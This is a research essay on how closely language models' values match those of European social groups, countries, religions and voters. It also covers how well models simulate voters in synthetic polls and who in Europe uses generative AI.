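The order of the denominations fits less well. If the widest gap in that comparison is between Muslims and Protestants, people without a religion, who are also included, can't be closer to the models than Protestants are. Geography is a likely reason. Many of Europe's Protestants live in the Nordic countries, where agreement is high for everyone, and many Nordic Lutherans belong to a church they rarely attend. Most Orthodox Christians live in south-eastern and eastern Europe, where agreement is often low. If Protestants lived in countries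 with an average deviation of +0.025 and Orthodox Christians in countries with an average of −0.025, a gap of 0.05 would appear even with no differences in agreement within any country.

The result for Muslims is harder to explain this way, because many of them live in Western Europe. But the ESS comparison doesn't weight countries by population, so Montenegro, with 1,609 respondents, counts for almost as much as the United Kingdom, with 1,684. Montenegro and Bulgaria have long-established Muslim minorities, whose members probably make up a much larger share of the Muslims in the survey than of Muslims in Europe.

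Views on gay rights alone are unlikely to explain the Muslim result. If the whole deviation of −0.035 came from the three questions on gay men and lesbians, Muslims would have to be about 2.7 points further from the models than the average person on each five-point scale (0.035 × 47 ÷ 3 × 5). *Do Muslims Have Different Attitudes and Voting Behaviour Than the Majority Populations* (van Oosten, 2025) reports a 2020 survey of 3,058 citizens of France, Germany and the Netherlands, 649 of them Muslim. Practising Muslims were more opposed to adoption by same-sex couples than non-religious members of the majority, but the two groups hardly differed on taxing the rich, support for the unemployed, climate policy or a law requiring equal pay for men and women. Much of the ESS gap therefore probably comes from other questions, such as the portraits of personal values, or from Muslims in other countries.

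Religious people may also find that models rarely mention religion in conversation. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and honesty. About 8 per cent of the answers mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. When Americans rated whether an answer to each question might refer to religion, they typically chose "maybe". The benchmark exaggerates the mismatch because it includes only the 150 questions, from an initial 343, on which people and models differed most. The study is better evidence that models give secular advice than that they hold secular values, because a model that doesn't suggest prayer isn't disagreeing with people who pray.

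### Why the under-represented are not simply TAN voters

Even if models are near the GAL end, the people furthest from them do not necessarily vote for TAN parties. Devout Christians often vote for other parties, and Muslims are among the people TAN parties most oppose.

Radical right parties often present themselves as defenders of Christian Europe. Minkenberg (2025), in *Religion and the Radical Right in West European Democracies*, interprets this as a use of Christianity as culture rather than a return to faith. Many religious people seem to stay away from these parties out of loyalty to Christian democratic and conservative ones, since *Christian Religiosity and Voting for West European Radical Right Parties* found religious people neither more nor less hostile to ethnic minorities than others. The evidence depends partly on the measure. Marcinkiewicz and Dassonneville (2023) found that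 more religious people rate themselves as more likely to vote for the radical right, which gives some support to the opposite view.

Muslims' votes are even further from the TAN pattern. *Muslims' Vote Choice* (Oshri and Itzkovitch-Malka, 2025) used ESS data from 18 Western European countries between 2002 and 2020 and found that Muslims vote for the left more than non-Muslims do, by a margin of over 30 per cent. Muslims who thought their group faced more discrimination were more likely to vote for the left, as were those in countries with stronger radical right parties. Muslims with a conservative view of the family can therefore still vote for the left, because they also vote on a shared interest in protection from discrimination.

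van Oosten found much smaller differences. In the Netherlands, Muslims were far more willing than non-religious members of the majority to consider DENK and far less willing to consider the radical right PVV, but in France and Germany the two groups had similar preferences. The two studies measure different things. van Oosten asked how likely people were ever to vote for each party, and the comparison group left out religious members of the majority, who tend to be further to the right.

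Muslim voters in Germany's 2025 election mostly chose left-wing parties, but few chose the Greens, the party that models usually agreed with most on the Wahl-O-Mat. The models agreed almost as much with the SPD and Die Linke. Brussels Signal's *Majority of German Muslims choose left wing parties in election poll shows* (2025) reports a poll in which 29 per cent of Muslim voters chose Die Linke, 28 per cent the SPD and only 4 per cent the Greens. Hyphen's *How German Muslims voted in the federal elections and why* (2025) cites the Greens' traditionally white, middle-class support as one reason for their low share.

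Other minorities are also under-represented, but less so than Muslims. People who don't feel part of their country's ethnic majority had a deviation of −0.01. People with a Western immigration background scored above average and those with a non-Western background below it, a difference of only 0.0068. "Western" here includes the Balkans and most of Eastern Europe but not Russia or Turkey. A Bulgarian family in Germany therefore counts as Western, although Bulgaria's population is further from the models than any other country's.

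These averages also depend on who agrees to an interview. As Oshri and Itzkovitch-Malka point out, the ESS is not designed to represent minorities, and people who feel little attachment to the country they live in may be less willing to take part. If those people's values are also further from the models', the true gaps are wider than the measured ones.

#### How questions on immigration could change the picture

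Religious conservatives and ethnic minorities may look similar because the 47 questions omit immigration, the issue that most clearly separates them. The European Social Survey (2024) asks about immigration in every round, and *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) lists six such questions in Round 11. Three ask how many immigrants of different kinds the country should allow, with four answer options. The other three ask, on eleven-point scales, whether immigration is good for the economy, cultural life and the country as a place to live.

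van Oosten found that Muslims were more favourable to immigration than non-religious members of the majority. Suppose the models were favourable too, and Muslims were closer to them than the average person by half a point on each of the first three questions and by 1.5 points on each of the others. Adding the six questions would then raise Muslims' deviation from −0.035 to about −0.016. A Christian who opposes both immigration and gay adoption would move further from the models. The models' answers to these questions are still missing, so it isn't known whether Muslims would remain the most distant group.

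Distance from TAN voters is easier to measure because the ESS records which party respondents voted for. Researchers could compare radical right voters' scores with those of Muslims, devout Catholics and everyone else in the same country.

### Do countries differ only because their people do?

The models agreed most with people in Scandinavia and central Europe, and least with people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is almost half a point on a five-point question, which is wider than the gap between any two groups on a single social characteristic. This comparison slightly favours countries, because the highest and lowest of 30 countries are likely to be further apart than the highest and lowest of a few denominations or age groups.

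Sweden might score higher than Bulgaria simply because it has more of the kinds of people who agree with the models anywhere. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix:

1. Use the fifteen social characteristics to estimate how likely each person is to live in each of the 30 countries. The method's first guess was right for 35 per cent of people, so the countries' populations do differ.
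2. Divide each person's survey weight by the estimated probability of living in the country where they actually live. People who are unusual for their country now count for more, and typical people count for less.
3. Recalculate each country's average. Any difference that came only from the social mix should disappear.

In the invented example below, two countries of equal size differ in their share of graduates, and people in country A also agree more with the models at each level of education.

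| | Country A | Country B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates' score | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.040 |
| Non-graduates' score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.040 |
| Share of graduates | 60% | 20% | |
| Average before reweighting | 0.644 | 0.588 | 0.056 |
| Average after reweighting | 0.636 | 0.596 | 0.040 |

A quarter of all graduates live in country B, so each graduate there gets a weight of 4. Two thirds of non-graduates live there, so each non-graduate there gets a weight of 1.5. These weights raise the share of graduates in B from 20 to 40 per cent, and similar weights lower it to 40 per cent in A. The remaining gap of 0.04 can't come from education.

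With the real data, reweighting changed the spread between countries very little. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the 30 country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The largest reduction was for Mistral Large, from 0.0168 to 0.0143, or about 15 per cent. For the other models it was between 1 and 8 per cent, but the estimates for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models were uncertain enough that there may have been no reduction.

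Differences in education, age or occupation therefore can't explain most of the gap between countries. Religion might explain more of it than the test suggests, because the countries still differed noticeably in denomination after reweighting. The procedure can give Swedish Orthodox Christians more weight, but there are too few of them to match the Orthodox share of the whole survey. To keep a few unusual people from dominating a country's average, Wightman and colleagues raised every estimated probability below 0.01 to 0.01, which affected 4.6 per cent of respondents. Excluding those people instead made little difference to the overall pattern, but Israel's deviation was close to zero with one method and about −0.02 with the other.

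Reweighting also leaves differences in wealth between countries, because the income brackets are relative to each country. How people feel about their income captures some of these differences, but probably not all. The remaining gap could therefore reflect national prosperity as well as national culture.

### How much of the variation country explains

Wightman and colleagues tested how well country predicts an individual's agreement with a model, which country averages don't show. They predicted individual scores from country alone, from the fifteen social characteristics alone, and from both. They fitted each prediction on nine tenths of the respondents and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until everyone had been in the test group once. The result is the share of the variation between individuals that the prediction explains. It is 0 per cent if the prediction does no better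 than guessing the overall average for everyone, and 100 per cent if it is always right.

Country alone explained between 15 and 22 per cent of the variation for eight of the ten models, 7.3 per cent for Mistral Large and 27.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. For every model, country explained about as much as all fifteen social characteristics combined, or more. Country and social characteristics together explained considerably more, from 27.8 per cent for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. More than half of the variation was therefore between people with the same country and social position, such as two Catholic nurses of the same age in the same Polish town.

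Country had much less influence on people's agreement with the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models on the 21 portraits of personal values. Its influence must therefore come largely from the other questions, which cover gay rights, gender, climate change, redistribution and trust. Wightman and colleagues suggest that such questions may capture a country's political climate and media. For example, two people who both value tradition might disagree about gay adoption because parties and newspapers in their countries treat it differently.

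This supports the cleavage hypothesis to some extent, since it implies that the distance between countries should be greatest on political questions. But trust, on which parties don't usually take opposite sides, could produce part of the same result. If Swedes were three points closer to the models than Bulgarians on each of the three questions about trust in other people, that would account for about a fifth of the gap between them. Being two points closer on each of the three questions about gay men and lesbians would account for a little over a quarter.

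Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, because country explained much more than social characteristics even on the portraits. One possible reason is its tendency to choose middle answers, which brings it closer to countries where people avoid the ends of the scale. But this is not a sufficient explanation, because Mistral Large has the same tendency, and country explained less for it than for any other model on the full set of questions.

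### Is the social pattern the same across Europe?

Letting social differences vary by country made the predictions only moderately better, so Wightman and colleagues infer that much the same differences exist throughout Europe. The earlier research they cite gives mixed support for this. Miles and Yeh found that the relationship between social characteristics and personal values varied significantly between countries, but Vilar, Liu and Gouveia found that culture made little difference to how values vary with age and gender. Both results could be right if the effects of religion or education differ between countries while those of age and gender are similar.

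The test is especially insensitive to differences that affect small groups. Suppose Muslims are 4 per cent of respondents, and their deviation is −0.05 in half the countries and −0.02 in the other half. Allowing for this difference between countries would explain only about 0.3 per cent more of the variation in individual scores. The flexible method could easily miss it, although it would matter a great deal to the Muslims affected.

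A more direct test would compare religious and non-religious people within each country. With 800 of each per country, the margin of error for the gap between them would be about ±0.006, small enough to clearly distinguish a gap of 0.03 in one country from a gap of 0.01 in another. Researchers could then check whether the gap is wider where parties disagree more about gay rights and the family, as the cleavage hypothesis predicts.

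The same social skew can align with party divisions in one country and cut across them in another, and the parties affected can differ. In much of Western Europe, a model that is far from devout Christians is also far from many Christian democratic voters. In Poland, where more religious people are more likely to support the radical right, the same distance puts it far from radical right voters. Elsewhere in the east, social position may predict voting less well, since *Dissecting electoral support for the far right* found smaller differences between far-right and other voters in Eastern Europe.

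### Is the East–West gap a centre–periphery divide?

The ESS results resemble Lipset and Rokkan's conflict between a capital and its provinces, but on a continental scale. If models express values common in wealthy Western countries, Bulgarians who use them are in a similar position to provincial schoolchildren whose textbooks came from the capital.

Asking models in local languages doesn't appear to remove the East–West gap. When Vicario and colleagues questioned GPT-4o mini in each country's own languages, its moral judgements varied between languages but still best matched those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model's answers also put Western and non-Western countries closer together than their populations' answers did, which resembles how a central culture can reduce differences on its periphery. The study covers one older model, and translation can itself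 introduce differences, but the results make English-only prompts less likely to be the main cause of the gap.

The location of the supposed centre is uncertain. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 to answer as a typical human and compared its answers with a map of national values. The model landed among Europe's Catholic countries, not among the Protestant ones, which include Sweden. But in the ESS comparison, Protestants were closer to the models than Catholics were.

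Liu and colleagues found that models agreed closely with World Values Survey respondents in Czechia and Slovakia, which seems to contradict an East–West divide. But they also found that models tend to agree more with countries whose opinions are close to the world average. Given how close each country is to that average, DeepSeek-R1 agreed less than expected with Slovaks and more than expected with people in some wealthy countries. These results weaken the idea that eastern Europe forms a single periphery, but not the idea that wealthy countries have an advantage.

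Neither study shows that the gap is a cleavage in Bartolini and Mair's sense. A common location can provide a social basis for one, and Eastern Europeans may share some values. But there is little sign that people from Estonia to Bulgaria see themselves as one group in conflict with the West, and no party represents them as one. They also have their own states, unlike the minorities that Lipset and Rokkan had in mind. "Periphery" reasonably describes where Eastern Europeans stand in relation to the models, but not a conflict that organises their politics.

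If a political conflict explains the gap between east and west, it is more likely to be the transnational cleavage, which divides people within each country. The ESS question on European unification could test this. If Bulgarians who want more integration are much closer to the models than Bulgarians with the same education and religion who want less, that cleavage explains part of the gap. If both groups are equally far from the models, the gap more likely reflects differences in national culture or prosperity.

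## Whether models reproduce cleavages when they answer as voters

Pollsters and researchers can also tell a model to answer as someone else, such as a 58-year-old woman who left school at sixteen and lives in a Polish village. Repeating this with thousands of profiles produces a sample of synthetic respondents, which costs far less than a survey. A skew can appear here too, because the model may misrepresent the people it imitates.

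This skew is separate from the skew in a model's default answers, which alignment scores measure. A model that favours adoption by same-sex couples could still predict accurately how many villagers oppose it, and a model whose default answers are equally close to everyone's could still portray villagers badly. The two skews may be connected in practice, since Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers stayed far from those of some under-represented groups even when the models were told to answer as members of those groups.

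### Correct totals and wrong groups

When a model answers as members of two groups, it can flatten, exaggerate or reverse the real difference between them. The invented example below shows that a model can make any of these errors and still get the national result right. In the example, graduates and non-graduates each make up half of the voters, and a radical right party wins 15 per cent of the vote.

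| | Support among graduates | Support among non-graduates | National result | Party Cleavage Index for non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real election | 5% | 25% | 15% | 33 |
| Flattened simulation | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Exaggerated simulation | 1% | 29% | 15% | 47 |
| Reversed simulation | 25% | 5% | 15% | −33 |

In the flattened simulation, the party's support is 10 points too high among graduates and 10 points too low among non-graduates, so the errors cancel. A pollster who checked only the national result would find no error in any of the three simulations, although one of them makes graduates the party's main supporters.

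### Reconstructing a result or remembering it

In a Czech study, language models' answers came close to a real election result. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 3,880 people from a representative survey and asked how each person had voted in the 2021 parliamentary election. The profiles, written in Czech, listed gender, age, education, region, district, size of municipality, employment, household income, self-rated living standard, and interest in politics.

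The model estimated how likely each person was to vote and, if they did, to choose each party. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of voting and a 50 per cent chance of then choosing a party counted as 0.4 of a vote for that party. The best simulations were off by an average of about 2.5 percentage points per party, comparable to good pre-election polls. If that average covers all nine options the models could choose from, the errors add up to 22.5 points, so about 11 per cent of the votes went to the wrong party.

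The models may also have reproduced the result from their training text, which extended to October 2023 or June 2024. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, its average error was 0.5 points, smaller than the error from simulating thousands of voters. The simulated total is therefore poor evidence that the models derived the result from the profiles.

The differences between the simulated voters are more informative, because the national result doesn't show who voted for whom. Education and age had the largest effects on the predictions of all four models, which fits the education divide that Gethin and colleagues describe. In GPT-4o's predictions, profiles that were more likely to vote for the Pirates and Mayors coalition were also more likely to vote for the centre-right Spolu coalition (correlation 0.76) and less likely to vote for the populist party ANO (−0.81).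 Real voters followed a similar pattern before the election, when many switched from the Pirates and Mayors to Spolu and almost none to ANO.

These results show that the models had learned which way education and age push Czech voters, but they do not show whether the models had learned how strong those effects are. An exaggerated education divide would produce the same pattern. The survey also recorded how people said they had voted, so a sharper test would compare each party's real and simulated support among people with the same education.

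The models made some recognisable mistakes. Neruda and colleagues compared the distances between parties in the simulation with those in the Chapel Hill expert ratings. GPT-4o came closest but still misplaced Spolu. GPT-4.1 nano gave 61 per cent of respondents no chance of voting, so its simulated result came entirely from the other 39 per cent. The study also cites earlier research that found political cynicism predicted support for ANO better than social characteristics did, which makes ANO's support hard to predict from a profile like this.

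An accurate total for one election is also weak evidence that the method would work for another. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) simulated several South Korean presidential elections. Its average error for 2022 was 2.1 points, but it overstated the winner's share in 2025 by about 12 points. For 2017 it gave the third-party candidate Ahn Cheol-soo 0.9 per cent of the vote, but he actually received 21.4 per cent.

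A model can't have memorised the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024), in *United in Diversity?*, used profiles of about 26,000 eligible voters in all 27 EU countries to predict the European Parliament election of June 2024. Von der Heyde (2025) later reported that GPT-4 Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83 per cent, compared with an actual average of 49 per cent, and named the winning party in only 11 of the 27 countries. Its predicted vote shares were off by 7 to 15 percentage points on average.

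Some of this error comes from the survey used to build the profiles. It was conducted a year earlier, and some people will have changed their minds since. People who agree to be interviewed are also more likely to vote than those who don't. Still, errors this large make it hard to take the Czech total as typical of what models can do when they don't know the result.

### Which voters the models misjudged

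In the European study, the errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing, and for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. Both patterns resemble the skew in default answers. The profiles included people's left–right position, interest in politics and views on the EU. When the researchers removed these and kept only social characteristics, the predictions became even worse. A model that reproduced cleavages well should have lost less accuracy, since the profiles still included age, education, occupation, class and place of residence.

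An earlier study, *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024), had GPT-3.5 predict how 1,905 people voted in Germany's 2017 federal election from profiles that included party identification and views on immigration and inequality. The model matched 46 per cent of individual votes. It predicted too many voters for the Greens and Die Linke, and too many non-voters, but its totals for the CDU/CSU and the SPD were about right.

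GPT-3.5 was worst at identifying people who voted for the AfD or the liberal FDP. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing a party's voters and wrongly assigning others to it, GPT-3.5 scored around 0.3 for each of these parties and 0.6 for the CDU/CSU. A statistical model given the same profiles scored above 0.5 for the AfD and the FDP. The statistical model had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the same votes it was predicting, but its scores show that the profiles contained information that GPT-3.5 didn't use.

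Party identification explains much of the problem. If a profile said that someone identified with a party, GPT-3.5 usually predicted a vote for that party. This is a sensible rule, but only half of AfD and FDP voters identified with the party they chose, and the model had little other information for predicting how the rest voted.

It also misread the cleavages themselves:

- In the survey, education and income helped to distinguish AfD voters from supporters of the Greens, Die Linke and the FDP. GPT-3.5 made little use of either.
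- People who wanted less immigration were less likely to vote for the Greens and more likely to vote for the AfD. GPT-3.5 reproduced only the first half of this pattern, so it took voters away from one end of the cultural divide without adding them to the other.
- GPT-3.5 made women more likely to vote for the Greens or Die Linke, and eastern Germans more likely to vote for Die Linke or the AfD. Neither difference appeared in the survey once von der Heyde and colleagues allowed for the other characteristics.

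GPT-3.5 therefore flattened the education divide and exaggerated the divides by gender and region. Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, found something similar when they asked models to answer as supporters of different parties, with various backgrounds, and name the most important problem facing Germany. Llama 2 underestimated how much answers differed by age and education and overestimated how much they differed by region, though most of these errors were small. Its answers were closest to those of Green and Die Linke supporters and furthest from those of AfD supporters.

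Simulated members of the same group also gave answers that were too similar. Another model, Mixtral, gave much less varied answers when the profile said the person supported the Greens or the AfD, as if each party's supporters had one main worry. For spring 2020, 92 per cent of Llama 2's answers were about health policy, while real Germans' answers varied far more, even at the start of the pandemic.

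Some groups almost disappear from simulated samples. Rakovics and Rakovics, in *Exploring the potential and limitations of large language models as virtual respondents*, simulated survey answers about interest in politics in Britain, France and Hungary. In the ESS sample for Hungary, 29.7 per cent of people were not at all interested. In the best simulation, the share was 4.7 per cent, even though the model was given five real people's answers before each prediction.

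A left-wing lean does not explain all these errors. In Atkinson and Saproza's study, Gemini recommended the AfD to 29 per cent of the German voters it advised, although just under 15 per cent had voted for the party, and it recommended Die Linke to fewer than 2 per cent. Recommending a party is a different task from predicting a vote, because many people who agree with the AfD on immigration vote for someone else. But the result shows that the direction of the error can depend on the information a model has about the voter and on its task.

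### How much a personal profile adds

If a model has learned cleavages, a detailed profile should make its answers more accurate. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, by Chuyao Wang, tested this with 42 ESS questions, 30 countries and two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Wang calculated the correlation between simulated and real country averages for each question.

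When Qwen was given only a person's gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation over the 42 questions was −0.03, so its answers did not reflect how countries differ. Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52, and the name alone worked just as well. Adding more characteristics did not consistently raise the correlation further, and with all 20 the median was 0.44.

Any cleavage would have to appear within countries, where the models reproduced almost none of the differences between real people's answers. The median correlation between real and simulated individual answers within a country was at most 0.028. A simple regression on five social characteristics reached 0.21, even though social position only weakly predicts opinions. Nearly all the variation in Qwen's answers within a country was random and changed when Wang reran the same prompts.

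Part of the failure came from how Wang presented the questions. Most prompts gave the answer scale as bare numbers, and on many questions where a low number meant agreement, Qwen ranked the countries backwards. The correlation was worst, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. In a follow-up with 22 questions, naming the two ends of the scale in words largely corrected this and raised the correlation within countries from 0.010 to 0.079. An unlabelled scale can therefore make a model seem to reverse a cleavage, but even with labels, Qwen recovered well under half of what the regression did.

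Averaging the survey answers of a country's neighbours was more accurate than using Qwen on 41 of the 42 questions. The typical error was 5.6 per cent of the scale's length for the neighbours' average and 18 per cent for Qwen. The average has the advantage of using real survey answers, but anyone running a European study already has those.

Larger models are slightly better at predicting individuals' answers. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models answer social surveys as people from more than 30 countries. GPT-4o picked the person's real answer 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for random guessing.

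A person's other opinions help a model simulate their answers more than their social position does. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. When the simulations were based on seven social characteristics, their answers were too close to the average. They also answered too many questions about money and arithmetic correctly and too seldom said they didn't know. Adding about 175 of each person's survey answers reduced both problems, though a simulation is less useful when so many answers have already been collected.

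### Newer models

Most of these models are old or small, and more recent ones are better at predicting how groups differ. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national answers to European opinion surveys and asked how groups defined by age, sex, education or region, for example, had answered. For 382 differences between a group and its country that were too large to be chance, the two models correctly predicted whether the group was above or below the national figure about 79 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. This counts a prediction equal to the national figure as half right. A statistical model based on each group's past answers scored 77 per cent.

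Imam's company sells a simulation system that competes with these models, so Imam had no commercial reason to overstate Claude's accuracy. The result is good evidence that current models can predict roughly which side of an issue a European group is on. But the test gave them the national figure, which accounts for most of their accuracy. Imam's own model was about as accurate as Claude on these surveys, and on a larger set of answers it had only about a tenth less error than assigning every group the national average.

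A model that has learned the direction of a difference can also exaggerate its size. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B predict the votes of people surveyed after three American presidential elections. About 85 per cent of individual predictions were right, but the predicted vote shares for some groups were off by 10 points or more.

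When Qi and colleagues removed education from the profiles, Claude's largest error for any education group fell by 64 per cent, with no loss of accuracy for individuals. Claude had probably been exaggerating the education divide, since removing education would have made no difference if Claude had been ignoring it. It may have counted the political difference between graduates and others twice, because the profiles also stated people's ideology, which already reflects much of that difference. Removing gender also helped, but removing race raised the average error for racial groups by more than 40 per cent, so a pollster can't know in advance which characteristics a model will misuse.

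The study's American test was easier than most European ones would be, because it included only people who voted for one of the two main parties. In a European election, a model that exaggerates the education divide could assign non-graduates to the radical right, the social democrats or abstention, so its errors may look different. There seems to be no comparable test yet of a current model on a European election by education, class and religion.

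The conflicting results are easier to reconcile given what each study measured. Models can reproduce the overall result of a familiar election, partly from memory. They can often predict which way a group leans, especially when they start from real national figures. They are much less reliable at predicting what a particular person thinks, how far a group leans, and how much its members disagree. A study of cleavages depends on the last two.

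### Polls and policy consultations

Synthetic polling is politically riskiest for the people whom pollsters find hardest to reach. Simulation is most attractive when real interviews are scarce, as they are for people who distrust surveys or don't vote. These people overlap with the groups that models have simulated badly, including people with no interest in politics and radical right voters who don't identify with a party. The errors are also hard to detect because there are few real answers to check them against.

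Suppose a ministry uses a language model to predict how less-educated rural residents would react to a tax on heating fuel. If the model understates the education divide, the ministry will underestimate the opposition and may be surprised by protests. Officials may also conclude from an exaggerated divide that these residents oppose every climate policy, and stop trying to persuade them. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) found simulations much less accurate for opinions on issues than for vote choice, so policy questions like this one may be harder to simulate than votes.

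A larger synthetic sample doesn't correct the model's errors, but it can make the results look more precise than they are. With 100,000 respondents, the usual margin of error is about 0.3 points, but that figure covers only chance and would be the same if the model's estimate for rural voters were off by 10 points. Qi and colleagues found that asking the model repeatedly didn't reduce the errors for groups, and that telling it to be fair could double them.

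Real data from a similar situation are a better safeguard. Imam also simulated how about 1,400 public transport users would respond to the closure of a metro section. Without a reference figure, 45 per cent of the simulated users changed their behaviour, almost regardless of the length of the delay. When the model started from a standard estimate based on travel times, 11.8 per cent did. The closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody knows which figure is more accurate, but a planner who saw only the first might order far too few replacement buses.

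Synthetic respondents can still be useful for trying out a questionnaire or suggesting which groups to interview. Before anyone uses them to estimate what the public thinks, they should pass a test on a recent survey that the model can't have seen:

1. Compare real and simulated answers within each group that matters politically, such as non-graduates in rural areas, as well as in total.
2. Check how much people in the group disagree with one another, since a correct average can hide a caricature.
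3. Compare the model with a cheap alternative, such as the group's answers in the previous survey or the average of neighbouring countries. If the model isn't clearly better, there is no reason to use it.

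## What political effects the skew could have

A skew in a model's answers can affect politics only if people use the model for something political, the skew appears in what it writes for them, and the answer changes what they think or how they vote. The skew is less certain to appear in conversation than in a questionnaire. To affect a cleavage, the change must also be larger in some groups than in others. There is good evidence on who uses models and on how far a model can move opinions when instructed to. Much less is known about the effects of a skew that nobody asked for, especially how they differ between social groups in Europe.

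The effect on a group can be written as a product:

Change in the group's average view = U × P × S

U is the share of the group that uses models, P is the share of those users who bring up a political subject, and S is how far those people move towards the model's position, in points on a 100-point scale. The first two rows of the table use Eurostat's figures for U, which are 49 per cent for highly educated people and 22 per cent for people with little formal education. All other values in the table are invented.

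| Assumption | Highly educated | Little formal education | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each political user moves 1 point | 0.49 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.15 | 0.22 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.04 | Widens by 0.10 |
| Less educated users start further away and move 3 points | 0.15 | 0.22 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.13 | Hardly changes |
| As above, but both groups use models equally | 0.15 | 0.49 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.44 | Narrows by 0.29 |

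The same skew could therefore widen the education divide, narrow it or leave it unchanged. A narrower divide wouldn't necessarily benefit less educated people, because it would result from their views moving closer to those of graduates.

### Who uses the models

Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the three months before a 2025 survey. The share was 49 per cent among people with a high level of formal education, 26 per cent among those with a medium level and 22 per cent among those with little or none. The gap between age groups was wider, with 64 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 having used these tools, against 7 per cent of those aged 65 to 74.

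The lowest education group includes both teenagers who haven't finished school and older adults who left early. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, shows that 47.2 per cent of this group in Czechia used generative AI, compared with 35.4 per cent nationally. Pupils probably explain this pattern, which also appears in Estonia, Lithuania and Latvia. Cleavage research describes adults who have completed their education, and among them the education gap in use is therefore likely to be wider than the headline figures suggest.

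People with little schooling have still taken up AI faster than they took up the internet. Watanabe matched each country's AI use in 2025 with the year in which a similar share of its population was online. In the 16 countries with a match, the median gap in use between people with high and low education was 28.6 percentage points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. Germany, France, Sweden and other countries where the internet spread early had no match, so this result may not hold for much of Western Europe.

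Richer people also tend to use AI more. Trindade Pereira and Dumitru (2026), in *As AI use surges across the EU*, found that people in the highest-income households were the main users in 22 of 25 EU countries. In Belgium and Slovakia, the poorest households reported the most use. People with more education or higher incomes thus tend both to use AI more and to agree with the models more. Women agree with the models slightly more than men do, but Eurostat found that fewer women had used generative AI (30 per cent, compared with 35 per cent of men).

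Use varies slightly more between countries than between education groups. In Bulgaria, whose population is furthest from the models, 23 per cent used them, compared with 48 per cent in Denmark. Romania had the lowest share in the EU, at 18 per cent. But *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) also cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 62 per cent of Romanians and 57 per cent of Danes used AI at least every few months. That survey asked about AI in general and over a longer period, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but inferring exposure from one ranking of countries is risky.

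Place of residence is the least documented of these divides. Eurostat's article gives no figures for it, although a copy of the underlying table in the European Institute for Gender Equality's *Individuals* has categories for cities, towns and rural areas. Evidence on skills suggests a modest gap. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus records higher digital literacy in towns than in cities* (2025), 85.4 per cent of people in EU cities and 77.6 per cent in rural areas had at least basic skills in handling information and data in 2023. *Addressing Digital and AI Skills Gaps in European Living Areas* (Ulfves, 2024), which draws on more than 4,000 respondents in eight EU countries, reports that people in small communities were usually more sceptical of AI.

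These figures go out of date quickly. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that about 40 per cent of people in a Eurobarometer survey from February and March 2026 used generative AI at least weekly. That is a larger share than had used it at least once in three months in Eurostat's survey a year earlier. The surveys' questions and samples differ, so the increase is only approximate.

### Who asks about politics

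Most of this use is unrelated to politics. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 per cent of respondents to its international survey used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025. Only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news. The figures cover many countries outside Europe. People also discuss politics with chatbots without thinking of it as news, for example when they ask about a tax or a school reform.

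Weekly use of chatbots for news was 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest. It was 19 per cent among people extremely interested in news and 7 per cent among those not very interested. In the ESS data, people interested in politics also agree more with the models. The people most likely to ask a chatbot about public affairs are therefore probably among those least likely to change their views as a result.

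Young people are by far the most exposed to chatbots, but the ten models in the ESS comparison had no generational skew in common, so the effect on young people will depend on which chatbot they use.

People also read model-written text without opening a chatbot. Google shows AI-generated summaries above some search results, and by March 2026 it had introduced them in every market in the Reuters Institute's survey except France. It restricts them for breaking news but shows them for questions about a story's background. A villager who has never used ChatGPT may still read a model's explanation of a carbon tax. Surveys of chatbot use therefore understate exposure to model-written text.

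### What groups lose by using models less

If under-represented groups, such as retired farm workers, use language models less, the skew has fewer chances to influence them. The people most exposed to it would then be graduates whose views are already close to the models'.

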